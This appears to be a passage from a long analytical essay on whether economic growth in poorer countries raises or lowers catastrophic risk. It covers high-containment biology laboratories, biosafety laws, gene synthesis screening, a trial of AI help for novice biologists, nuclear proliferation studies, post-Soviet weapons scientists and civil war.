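King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) has the most detailed count of BSL-4 laboratories. At the start of 2023, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned, in 27 countries altogether. That total of 69 is up from 59 in 2021 and 25 about a decade earlier, according to The Japan Times (2023). Morse (2025), in *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, attributes the growth to outbreaks including SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.

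At least 40 of the 51 operating laboratories were in high-income countries, by the World Bank's income groups at the time. Of the 18 planned or under construction, nine were in middle-income countries: four in India and one each in Brazil, China, Côte d'Ivoire, Kazakhstan and the Philippines. No low-income country had or planned one.

Rich countries are also still building BSL-4 laboratories. The Spanish government expects to open its own in 2027, El País reports. Canada has finished building its second, in Saskatoon, and the director expects regulators to certify it in 2027, according to Global News' *Saskatoon’s VIDO expecting high containment lab certification next year*.

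BSL-4 laboratories do only a small part of the world's work with dangerous pathogens. Filippa Lentzos, who helped produce the King's College count, called them "the very tip of the iceberg" in Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity*. There are far more BSL-3 laboratories, the next level down, but nobody knows exactly how many because there is no comprehensive international register. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 3,515 in 149 countries, 47.1% of them in the United States. A 2022 search of scientific publications found BSL-3 laboratories in only 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*. Such a search can easily miss a hospital laboratory that diagnoses tuberculosis but publishes nothing.

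Some of the riskiest experiments take place in "BSL-3+" laboratories, which add precautions to the ordinary BSL-3 rules. Scientists have used them to reconstruct the 1918 flu virus and to make other pathogens more transmissible. King's College London found 57 of these laboratories, 40 of them in Europe and North America. It found no international guidance on what the extra precautions should be, and little or no research showing that they are sufficient.

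Halstead is therefore partly right. Laboratories equipped for the most dangerous experiments are still mainly in rich countries, but the ability to grow and study ordinary dangerous pathogens has already spread to much of the world.

### Whether safety rules arrive in time

King's College London also scored the laws of all 27 countries. The scores cover biosafety (preventing accidents), biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse) and oversight of dual-use research. Researchers looked for 41 features, such as a national list of dangerous pathogens, an agency that enforces the rules and a duty to report accidents. Most features earn one point if a law or regulation covers them. A national law on dual-use research earns four points, while voluntary guidelines earn almost nothing.

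The table gives the average for each income group, calculated from the country scores.

| Income group in early 2023 | Countries | Biosafety (out of 20) | Biosecurity (out of 18) | Dual-use oversight (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| Upper-middle | 7 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| Lower-middle | 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Richer countries generally have more rules, which fits the idea that people demand more safety as their incomes rise. But income does not guarantee good laws. Saudi Arabia, a rich country planning its first BSL-4 laboratory, has the lowest total score, 3 out of 48. Kazakhstan scores 30, more than Switzerland's 24. Dual-use oversight is weak almost everywhere. Canada scores 9 out of 10, but the United States and Britain score 5, and China, Singapore and Spain score 0.

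These scores measure written laws, not whether laboratories obey them. Britain scores 18 out of 20 for biosafety, but in 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. China also scores 18. In 2004, researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS at work and started a small outbreak that killed the mother of one of them. Both accidents happened years before the countries were scored, so the rules may have improved in between. The scores can also miss good practice, because a laboratory may follow stricter rules than its government requires.

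The results also depend on where the scorer sets the threshold. King's College London rates 21 of the 27 countries as high on biosafety and 12 as high on biosecurity. According to SciTechDaily, only about a quarter of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored high for biosafety and biosecurity on the Global Health Security Index, which is led by the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative.

The King's College researchers estimated whether governments can enforce their rules by combining existing measures of corruption, accountability and political rights, then ranked the 27 countries against one another. Twelve of the 51 operating laboratories were in countries that ranked in the bottom half for governance, compared with ten of the 18 planned or under construction. This is the best evidence that new laboratories are more often in countries with weaker oversight, though a low rank among these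 27 does not mean a country is badly governed by world standards.

Gregory Koblentz, a co-author of the count, said that some countries had built laboratories without local regulations or meaningful oversight, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Research with exotic viruses risks a deadly outbreak, scientists warn* (2023). India shows why oversight should come before new laboratories. It had two operating BSL-4 laboratories and planned four more, but it scored only 11 out of 48. If all six do similar work, each must be three times as safe as the first two were to keep the country's total accident risk from rising. About three quarters of the world's BSL-4 laboratories are in cities, where an escaped virus would quickly reach people it could infect.

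Governments have time to pass laws before planned laboratories start work, and they can also borrow knowledge from abroad. *Laboratory biosafety* finds that the most influential institutions in biosafety research are mainly in the United States and Europe, and the director of the Saskatoon laboratory wants to train people who will strengthen the workforce in other countries. Learning from others this way is a form of catch-up growth, and it does much less harm than learning from accidents.

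### What the same growth adds to public health

In Oman, the health ministry's new Central Public Health Laboratory has secure rooms, as well as equipment for detecting outbreaks. It cost about 18.2 million rials ($47 million), according to Zawya's *Oman*. Its staff can sequence genes, test for flu and polio, and train other laboratory workers. The ministry's laboratories carried out about 22.9 million tests in 2025. These tests keep staff and equipment ready for a pandemic, though most are unrelated to one.

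Early detection is valuable even if a country can do little else. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak ten days sooner means finding it at a quarter of the size. Other countries gain time too, as they did when South African scientists reported Omicron. Hospitals mainly help the people they treat, though those that can isolate patients also slow the spread. Vaccine factories help other countries if governments let them export.

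The Global Health Security Index is meant to measure this capacity. It scores countries on how well they prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms, and political and other risks. In 2019, it ranked the United States first and Britain second. By the end of 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than 800,000 Americans, and both countries had done worse than many with lower scores.

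The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022, *The Lancet*) compared 177 countries and territories and, after adjusting for factors such as age, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another, and where there was less corruption. One explanation is that preparedness scores can measure laboratories and emergency plans, but not whether a president will use them or whether people will follow advice.

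Poor data and differences in age may also hide the benefits of preparedness. A country with few laboratories misses many infections and deaths, so it can look more successful than it was. Rich countries have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people. Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have lower death rates. Nuzzo helped to develop the index, so she had an interest in the result, but the adjustments are reasonable.

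Growth therefore probably helps a country withstand a pandemic, though less than the index suggested in 2019. Growth can pay for a sequencing laboratory within a few years, but it may not make people trust the health ministry. The evidence also comes from a virus that killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected. If an engineered virus were much deadlier, people might follow advice more readily, but hospitals would also fill sooner.

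### Who checks orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists in a country with few suppliers can order synthetic DNA from abroad, which saves them time in developing tests and vaccines. But a malicious customer might also order DNA that helps to make a pathogen. Suppliers can screen orders by checking the customer and the requested sequence, and investigating if either raises concern.

In 2023, King's College London credited only two of the 27 countries, France and the United States, with government measures on screening gene synthesis orders, making this the rarest of all the biosecurity features. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but it cannot compel non-members to do the same.

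Several governments have acted since then, mostly without making screening compulsory. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous biological research then directed officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the European Union.

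Growth in a middle-income country adds customers and, later, suppliers. The new customers add less risk if they buy from companies that already screen orders. But a new domestic supplier may not be covered by any existing rule, and foreigners can order from it too. A rich country can reduce this risk by requiring importers and grant recipients to use suppliers that screen. Paying for screening elsewhere would also help, because a company in a poor country pays to check its orders while the whole world benefits.

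### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

Making a biological weapon takes skill as well as money and materials. Clancy cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which argues that the main obstacle has been the difficulty of the biological work itself. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down. If AI could teach this skill, the number of trained biologists in a country would matter less.

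Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

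Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this difference does not show that AI made people worse. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

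Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed.

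The participants' behaviour helps explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and novices could not always recognise the errors. Two fifths of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the core tasks, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

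The trial does not measure the danger from today's models, which are considerably more capable. The researchers also gave participants only four hours of training in using AI. But they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. Someone acting alone would have to find the equipment and materials and combine the steps.

AI developers have been more cautious than these results might seem to require. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5, which participants could use from August, as "High" risk in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It treated the successors it released over the following months the same way. Both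 companies' decisions were precautions, so they do not contradict the trial.

AI could make the spread of laboratories more important. An AI model can explain a procedure to someone in any country, but it cannot supply an incubator. If AI makes each person with laboratory access 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and growth doubles the number of people with access, the expected number of successes rises 2.8 times. (The doubling is invented, and hardly any of these people would want to do harm.)

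### A one-year pause in science

Clancy's estimate of the value of science starts from a thought experiment. A parent expects a "time of perils" to begin on the day their child is born. From then on, small groups can engineer deadly viruses, and everybody faces an extra annual risk of death, d. The parent cannot prevent this period but can delay it a year by pausing all science for that long. The pause would also deprive the parent's grandchild of some of the benefits of science.

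Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The gain is x + y of the grandchild's lifetime welfare, where x comes from higher income and y from longer life. Science is worth continuing if

2d < x + y.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. He values a year of healthy life at 2 units and a 0.25% rise in income at 0.0025 units, so x is 0.125%. World life expectancy had been rising by about 0.34 years a year, and he attributes 56% of this to science. Science therefore adds about 0.19 years to a life of 72.8 years, so y is 0.261%. The break-even value of d is half the sum of x and y, or about 0.2% a year. His most realistic full model, in which health gains gradually become harder, lowers the break-even value to 0.13%.

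To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used the tournament of superforecasters and experts. Nobody forecast d directly, so he inferred it from their answers about pandemics in 2030, 2050 and 2100, and assumed that the dangerous period would start in about 2037 or 2038. The table shows how much the two groups differ.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra annual risk of death (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
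| Equivalent number of pandemics like COVID-19 in 2021 | one every 48 years | one every 2.5 years |
| Value of a dollar of science, relative to a dollar for someone earning $50,000 | 68 | 48 |
| Annual risk of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Years of present welfare the future must be worth for a pause to be better | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 470 |

Without any time of perils, the value in the third row would be 69. Both groups' estimates of d are well below the break-even value, so only the risk of extinction could make a pause the better choice.

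Clancy gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters. People who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave a much higher chance of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier exercise, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks by the groups in question between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one occurred. This last reason is weak, since one attack is quite likely when the expected number is 2.75. The tournament also had only 14 biosecurity experts, so their median could easily have been different.

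A pause might not delay the danger, because the necessary discoveries may already be in published papers that AI could make easier to use. Faster science might also shorten the dangerous period, as Karnofsky argued. Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, but he does not multiply this by the value of the whole future, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

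### Whose science, and whose gain

Clancy's pause applies to the whole world, but most research is done in rich countries and China. If Sub-Saharan Africa's research were typical, stopping all of it for a year would delay world science by only about two days. His estimate therefore applies mainly to growth that funds frontier research, and it gives little reason to oppose growth in Malawi.

The dangers of science can also spread faster than its benefits. Clancy assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become a useful technology in countries like the United States, and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus from one of those countries could cross borders within weeks. People in poor countries could therefore face the danger decades before they get much of the benefit.

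Catch-up growth could shorten that wait. Clancy discounts the future by 2% a year, mostly because the world may change too much for past trends to continue. At that rate, benefits that arrive after 64 years instead of 74 are worth about 22% more. Adopting existing medicines and technology faster requires no new discoveries, so it would not necessarily bring the time of perils forward.

The spread of laboratories could make the period more dangerous, however, if it gives many more people the means to engineer a virus. If it raised the annual risk, d, by 10% for 50 years, it would do as much harm as starting the dangerous period five years earlier at the original level of risk. A country like India, with many trained biologists, a growing biotechnology industry and low oversight scores, is the most likely to have such an effect. Malawi would first have to build much of the scientific workforce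 that India already has, and its early spending on laboratories would mostly go towards diagnosing diseases its people have now.

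## Weapons programmes when incomes rise and when they collapse

Most of the high-security laboratories in poorer countries are too new to show how growth affects the danger. Nuclear weapons have a much longer record. Since 1945, dozens of countries have become rich enough to build them, a few have built them while very poor, and one nuclear power has gone through an economic collapse.

*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts ten countries that have obtained nuclear weapons and 32 that have at some time had nuclear latency, roughly the ability to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium. At least 22 countries therefore had much of the ability needed to build a bomb but never got one.

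### Income and the decision to build a bomb

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, studied 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and divided the path to a bomb into three stages. A country explores the option when, for example, its leaders authorise a study of it. It pursues a bomb when it makes an explicit effort to build one, and acquires one when that effort succeeds. Singh and Way used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country enters a stage in a given year if it has not already done so.

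Richer countries were more likely to move towards a bomb. So were countries that faced external threats, had no great power to protect them or traded little with the rest of the world. But the effect of income bends. Growth raises the hazard in poor countries, then has less and less effect, and eventually lowers it. A simple equation with this shape is

ln h = a + bY − cY²,

where h is the hazard of starting a programme and Y is income per person in thousands of dollars. The hazard peaks at Y = b/(2c). If b is 0.4 and c is 0.02, the peak is at $10,000. Growth from $2,000 to $4,000 then multiplies the hazard by 1.75, while growth from $12,000 to $14,000 multiplies it by 0.79. (These values are invented to show the shape.)

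Singh and Way's curve resembles the one in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where risk rises and then falls as people grow richer. But Singh and Way's curve comes largely from comparing different countries, so it does not prove that any one country becomes safer as it grows. Many of the rich countries without a bomb were American allies, which may be why they did not build one. Singh and Way allowed for alliances, but such adjustments are never perfect.

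Jo and Gartzke (2007) examined separately which countries started nuclear weapons programmes and which had a bomb. Technological capability, measured by ingredients such as uranium deposits, trained specialists and enough electricity, helped to predict which countries started programmes, while economic capability helped to predict which ones had a bomb. Security concerns mattered for both. A country might therefore start a programme with a small group of trained people but need a larger economy to build a bomb.

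Way later got a different result for income. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) found no significant link between income per person and the pursuit of nuclear weapons, although a broad index of material and military resources did predict pursuit. The two results for income may be compatible, because Way and Weeks did not allow for an effect that changes direction as income rises. If higher income makes pursuit more likely among poor countries and less likely among rich ones, the two effects could partly cancel out in their estimate.

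### Many explanations and few bombs

Historians don't always know when a secret programme began. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely check whether different dates would change their findings. Singh and Way start South Africa's programme in 1974, for example, while Jo and Gartzke start it in 1971. An updated version of Singh and Way's data counts Egypt and Libya as having pursued a bomb but not Sweden or Yugoslavia, while Jo and Gartzke's counts Sweden and Yugoslavia but not Egypt or Libya. There are so few cases that adding or removing a handful can change the conclusion, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out.

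Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered important. If none of them had any effect, one or two would still pass the usual test of significance by luck. Bell used three methods:

- He estimated the effect of each variable again and again, alongside many different combinations of the others, to see whether the result survived.
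- He fitted models to some of the cases and used them to predict the rest.
- He let a computer repeatedly divide the data into groups, which can reveal complicated relationships that a simple equation would miss.

Only a minority of the variables explained past proliferation well, and even fewer improved predictions. Prediction is especially hard because so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. Someone who guessed that no country would ever acquire them would be right about 185 of today's 195 countries.

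Solingen and Malnight (2023) accept most of Bell's criticism in their response, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, and explain that he does not conclude that these variables have no effect. One of his reasons is that an effect may be indirect. For instance, growth pays for universities, which train physicists. If a researcher compares only countries with equal numbers of physicists, income may seem not to matter even though it paid for their training.

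It is therefore reasonable to believe growth makes a bomb easier to build, but nobody can calculate from these studies how much an extra billion dollars would change a country's chance of building one.

### Poor countries that succeeded

*Bombs and Dollars* (2017), by the nuclear analyst Joshua Pollack for Arms Control Wonk, compares the economies of the ten countries at the time of their first nuclear test, or when they could first have held one. The table shows five of these countries. The figures for output per person are rough calculations from his totals.

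| Country and year | Output, in billions of 1990 dollars | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945 | 1,645 | $11,700 |
| China, 1964 | 450 | $650 |
| Israel, 1967 (no confirmed test) | 17 | $6,100 |
| India, 1974 | 500 | $820 |
| North Korea, 2006 | 25 | $1,000 |

China had the lowest output per person of all ten, and its test came a few years after a famine that killed tens of millions. But it had a very large population, and its government could concentrate a small surplus from each person on one project. Pollack therefore considers total output a better measure of what a government can afford. Even total output did not have to be large, since Israel managed with about a hundredth of America's 1945 output.

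North Korea kept its nuclear programme going through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and had carried out six tests by 2017. According to American intelligence, it also helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Sanctions made North Korea poorer without ending its programme. Pollack cites an article by the political scientists Nicholas Miller and Vipin Narang, who found that most theories of proliferation had failed to predict North Korea's bomb.

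Pakistan got important technology from a rich country. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took home designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the names of companies that supplied the parts. Khan later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and also supplied Libya with a bomb design.

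Khan's network did much of its business through Dubai, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, apparently without anyone there knowing their purpose. In October 2003, Western authorities seized some of these parts from a ship on its way to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television a few months later.

Catch-up growth had given Malaysia good precision engineering, which a foreign customer could use for a weapons programme even though the Malaysian government was not trying to build a bomb. Growth can therefore add to the danger even in a country with peaceful intentions. But Libya's experience also shows that money can do little without skill. Its government had plenty of oil revenue, yet much of the equipment it had bought was still in boxes when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

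### Ability and motive

The chance that a country gets a bomb is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose these are 10% and 20%, which gives 2% overall. If growth doubles the chance of success but better relations with a neighbour halve the chance that the country tries, the total is still 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote two politicians whose countries had different motives. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Pakistan had lost a war and the territory where half its population lived in 1971, and Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started a weapons programme in 1972. In 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device, Bhutto said that Pakistan would not risk its economic future on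 a nuclear programme if it was satisfied with its conventional weapons.

Brazil's case is more complicated than the admiral's remark suggests. Its armed forces were secretly developing uranium enrichment while he was minister, and some researchers count the country as having pursued a bomb until 1990. A government may want much of the ability to build a bomb even if it has no enemy to use one against.

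Leaders can also want a bomb to protect themselves from being overthrown by a foreign power. Way and Weeks expected this motive to be strongest in "personalist" dictatorships, where neither the army nor a ruling party can restrain the leader. Using the updated Singh and Way dates, they found that these governments were pursuing a bomb in 7% of years, compared with 2.1% for all others. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%. Way and Weeks count Mao's China and North Korea as personalist. If they are right, growth under such a leader is more worrying than the same growth under a leader whom others can restrain.

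How a country grows may matter too. Solingen has long argued that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment have more reason to give up nuclear weapons, because sanctions would ruin their economic plans. Solingen and Malnight report a strong association since the 1970s between opening an economy and giving up nuclear weapons. They note that a political commitment to openness was not among Bell's 31 variables, so his tests do not count against it.

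South Korea only partly fits the theory. President Park Chung-hee began opening the economy in 1964, yet his government pursued a nuclear bomb in the early 1970s. It stopped under pressure from the United States, on which it depended for both trade and defence. Openness gave the United States a way to change the government's decision, though it did not remove the motive for seeking a bomb.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that building nuclear power reactors gives a country more technical ability, but also attracts foreign attention and makes the country more dependent on foreign suppliers. A secret weapons programme is then easier to detect, and sanctions do more damage. This would help explain why so many rich countries with nuclear power have no nuclear weapons.

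Malawi has little ability or motive to build nuclear weapons. It has a uranium mine but cannot enrich the uranium, and no neighbour threatens to invade. An extra billion dollars a year would hardly change either fact.

### When a nuclear power becomes poor

When a country's economy collapses, the money for weapons programmes disappears, but the weapons and the people who know how to make them remain, so a collapse does not simply reverse the effects of growth.

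Russia's output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes how scientists' salaries plummeted and little money was left for research. Few young people joined the profession. In 1996, Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories, killed himself after months of being unable to pay his staff. The institutes that had secretly developed biological weapons also lost much of their funding, and some of these institutes kept smallpox, anthrax and plague.

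Security also suffered. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. He hoped to sell it to make up for his shrinking pay. The police caught him by accident when they arrested some of his acquaintances for another theft. The amount was too small for a bomb, but nobody at the institute had noticed it was missing.

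American officials worried most about scientists selling their knowledge to governments such as those of Iran, Iraq and North Korea. According to Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), few had apparently done so by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. Most took ordinary jobs instead, and many became traders or handymen in Russian cities.

Scientists could also pass on knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that Russian institutions were training foreigners in skills useful for weapons. In July 1998, the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, pointed out that one or two spies could do serious damage, as Klaus Fuchs had done when he gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet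 Union. Even a very low rate of defection could therefore matter. If 10,000 scientists had the relevant knowledge, a fifth of them were willing to consider an offer, and one in a thousand of those willing received a serious one, two might go.

### Paying the scientists to stay

In 1991, Congress started the programme that became Cooperative Threat Reduction. It helped Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to transport, store and dismantle weapons and to secure biological materials (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The United States and other governments also supported separate science centres in Moscow and Kiev, which gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research. The financier George Soros funded emergency grants, typically of $500, for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists.

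The best direct evidence on scientists' intentions comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), in which Ball and Gerber asked 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About 20% said they would. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but those who had received Russian grants were not.

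The survey was taken more than a decade after the collapse, so the temptation had lasted a long time. But considering a job is very different from accepting one, and some scientists may have hidden their real views. The grants were also not assigned at random, and scientists who already had friends and colleagues in the West may have been both more likely to win one and less interested in moving to Iran. This could also explain the difference between Western and Russian grants, though that difference could also mean that regular contact with Western colleagues matters more than the money.

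Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, separated cause from effect better by comparing scientists who just qualified for a Soros grant with those who just missed out. The programme used a formula to decide who was eligible, so the two groups had almost the same records and should have had similar careers without the grants. Ganguli found that a grant more than doubled the number of papers published by scientists near the cutoff. It also made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted for years.

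At $500 each, 28,000 grants cost about $14 million. This small sum had such an effect only because Soviet scientists had become so poor. The same grant would do almost nothing for a physicist in California. But Ganguli studied scientists' careers and did not measure the effect on weapons. The Soros grants went to scientists who published, and many weapons scientists could not publish their work. Staying in science was probably safer than selling secrets, but some of those who left would have taken harmless jobs, such as running a shop.

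Governments also found it hard to pay the right people. In 1994 the US Department of Energy began a programme to move weapons scientists into civilian jobs. Digges (2008) reported that congressional auditors later found much of the money had gone to scientists too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, and had helped Russia and Ukraine train new scientists. The programme reduced a danger in 1994 but may have slightly increased it by 2008, when the Russian economy had recovered and Russia could pay its own scientists.

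The programmes probably helped, especially in the first few years, and they were cheap compared with the damage a single nuclear or biological weapon could do. It is much less certain that they prevented a disaster. Most scientists might have stayed in their own countries anyway, because they had families there and little wish to live in North Korea.

### What carries over to AI and biotechnology

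A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. This material is scarce, and making it usually takes a large plant that inspectors can find. The equivalent inputs in AI and biology are harder to control.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest things to get | fissile material | advanced chips or a trained model | laboratory skill and, for some work, a sample |
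| Whether a thief can make more | not without a large plant | yes, by copying the model | yes, by growing the sample |
| Peaceful reasons to want the technology | electricity, medicine | almost any kind of business | medicine, farming |

Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, because few companies can make the best ones and data centres are hard to hide. But a trained model is software, so a thief can copy it, leave the original in place and give copies to any number of people. Smirnov's theft, by contrast, left his institute with less uranium, and a careful count would have revealed the loss. Training a new model still requires the chips.

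Biological skill spreads mostly through ordinary science. Ganguli also studied papers that Soviet scientists had written before some of them moved to the United States. After a scientist moved, citations to their old papers rose relative to those of similar papers by scientists who had stayed. This suggests that knowledge travels with people even when the results are already in print. Ganguli found that migrants in the life sciences and chemistry did more to spread ideas in their new country than those in physics and mathematics. Nearly all of this knowledge is useful and harmless, so a government could not restrict it the way it restricts plutonium.

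The record of nuclear restraint is also a poor guide to what rich countries will do with AI. A bomb earns its owner no money, so a safe and prosperous country such as Japan has little to gain from building one. Advanced AI can be very profitable, so even a country without enemies has a reason to develop it. Singh and Way's finding that countries become less likely to seek the bomb at high incomes may therefore not hold for AI.

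The statistics cover only governments, whereas a small group might be able to make a biological weapon. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons. Those attempts failed, but in 1995 the cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Although Japan's wealth gave its government little reason to want such weapons, it also supplied the cult with money and chemists.

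The Soviet experience applies best to biology. A laboratory that loses its funding may still have dangerous pathogens in its freezers, and its staff may be unable to find similar work nearby. If growth brings a new high-security laboratory to a middle-income country, the country will therefore need to keep funding it through the next recession. AI researchers who lose their jobs can usually find others, because many companies want to hire them. But an AI company close to bankruptcy would still hold its models, and might cut spending on the staff who guard them.

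## Income, civil war and stability in poorer countries

Russia's collapse in the 1990s left weapons scientists short of pay and uranium badly guarded. Most poor countries have no such scientists or materials, but many have had civil wars. Karnofsky expected faster development in poor countries to reduce catastrophic risk. One way it might do so is by making those countries more stable. This requires that growth makes poor countries more peaceful and that peace there makes a global catastrophe less likely. Researchers have studied the first claim for decades but have hardly studied the second.

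### Poor countries have more civil wars

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) analysed civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They estimated how the chance of a new war varies with one feature of a country when its other features are typical.

| Feature of an otherwise typical country | Chance that a civil war starts within ten years |
|---|---|
| Income of $573 per person (poorer than 90% of cases) | 18% |
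| Income of $1,995 (the median) | 11% |
| Income of $9,505 (richer than 90% of cases) | 1% |
| 1.4 million people | 6.4% |
| 56.3 million people | 16.4% |
| No mountains | 6.5% |
| About half mountainous | 13.2% |
| Oil makes up at least a third of exports | 21% |

Fearon and Laitin found that, on average, $1,000 less income per person (in 1985 dollars) was associated with 41% higher odds of a new civil war each year. The link also held among the former colonies of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between the West and everywhere else. Ethnic diversity made no clear difference once they allowed for income. They think poor countries have more civil wars because their governments have weak armies and few roads, so a small band of rebels can survive in the hills.

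Collier and Hoeffler, in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, found a similar link but put more weight on what a recruit gives up by joining a rebellion. In their model, a typical country has an 11.5% chance of a new civil war in a five-year period. One extra percentage point of yearly growth lowers this to 10.4%, and raising the share of boys in secondary school by ten percentage points lowers it to 8.6%. The chance is about 32% just after a war ends and then falls by roughly one percentage point a year, so a country that has recently made peace has the most to gain from reducing the risk.

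Growth takes a long time to produce the differences in the table. A country that starts at $573 per person and grows by 5% a year needs about 26 years to reach $1,995, and its ten-year risk would then have fallen by seven percentage points.

The comparison also cannot show that poverty causes war, because war causes poverty too. The World Bank estimated in June 2025 that output per person in fragile and conflict-affected economies had shrunk by an average of 1.8% a year since 2020, while growing by 2.9% a year in other developing economies. Investors may leave before the fighting starts, so low growth can precede a war without causing it. A corrupt government can also cause both poverty and rebellion.

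### Using rainfall to separate cause from effect

To find out whether low income causes war, researchers need something that changes income but has no other connection with war. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) uses rainfall, which neither rebels nor corrupt ministers can control. Farmers irrigate only 1% of cropland in the median African country, so a dry year usually means a bad harvest.

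"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. It first estimated how economic growth responds to rainfall. When rainfall was 20% lower than the year before, growth was about one percentage point lower in the same year and a little over half a point lower in the next. It then tested whether the part of growth that rainfall predicts also predicts conflict. A conflict counted if fighting between a government and an organised opponent killed at least 25 people in a year, which happened in 27% of the observations.

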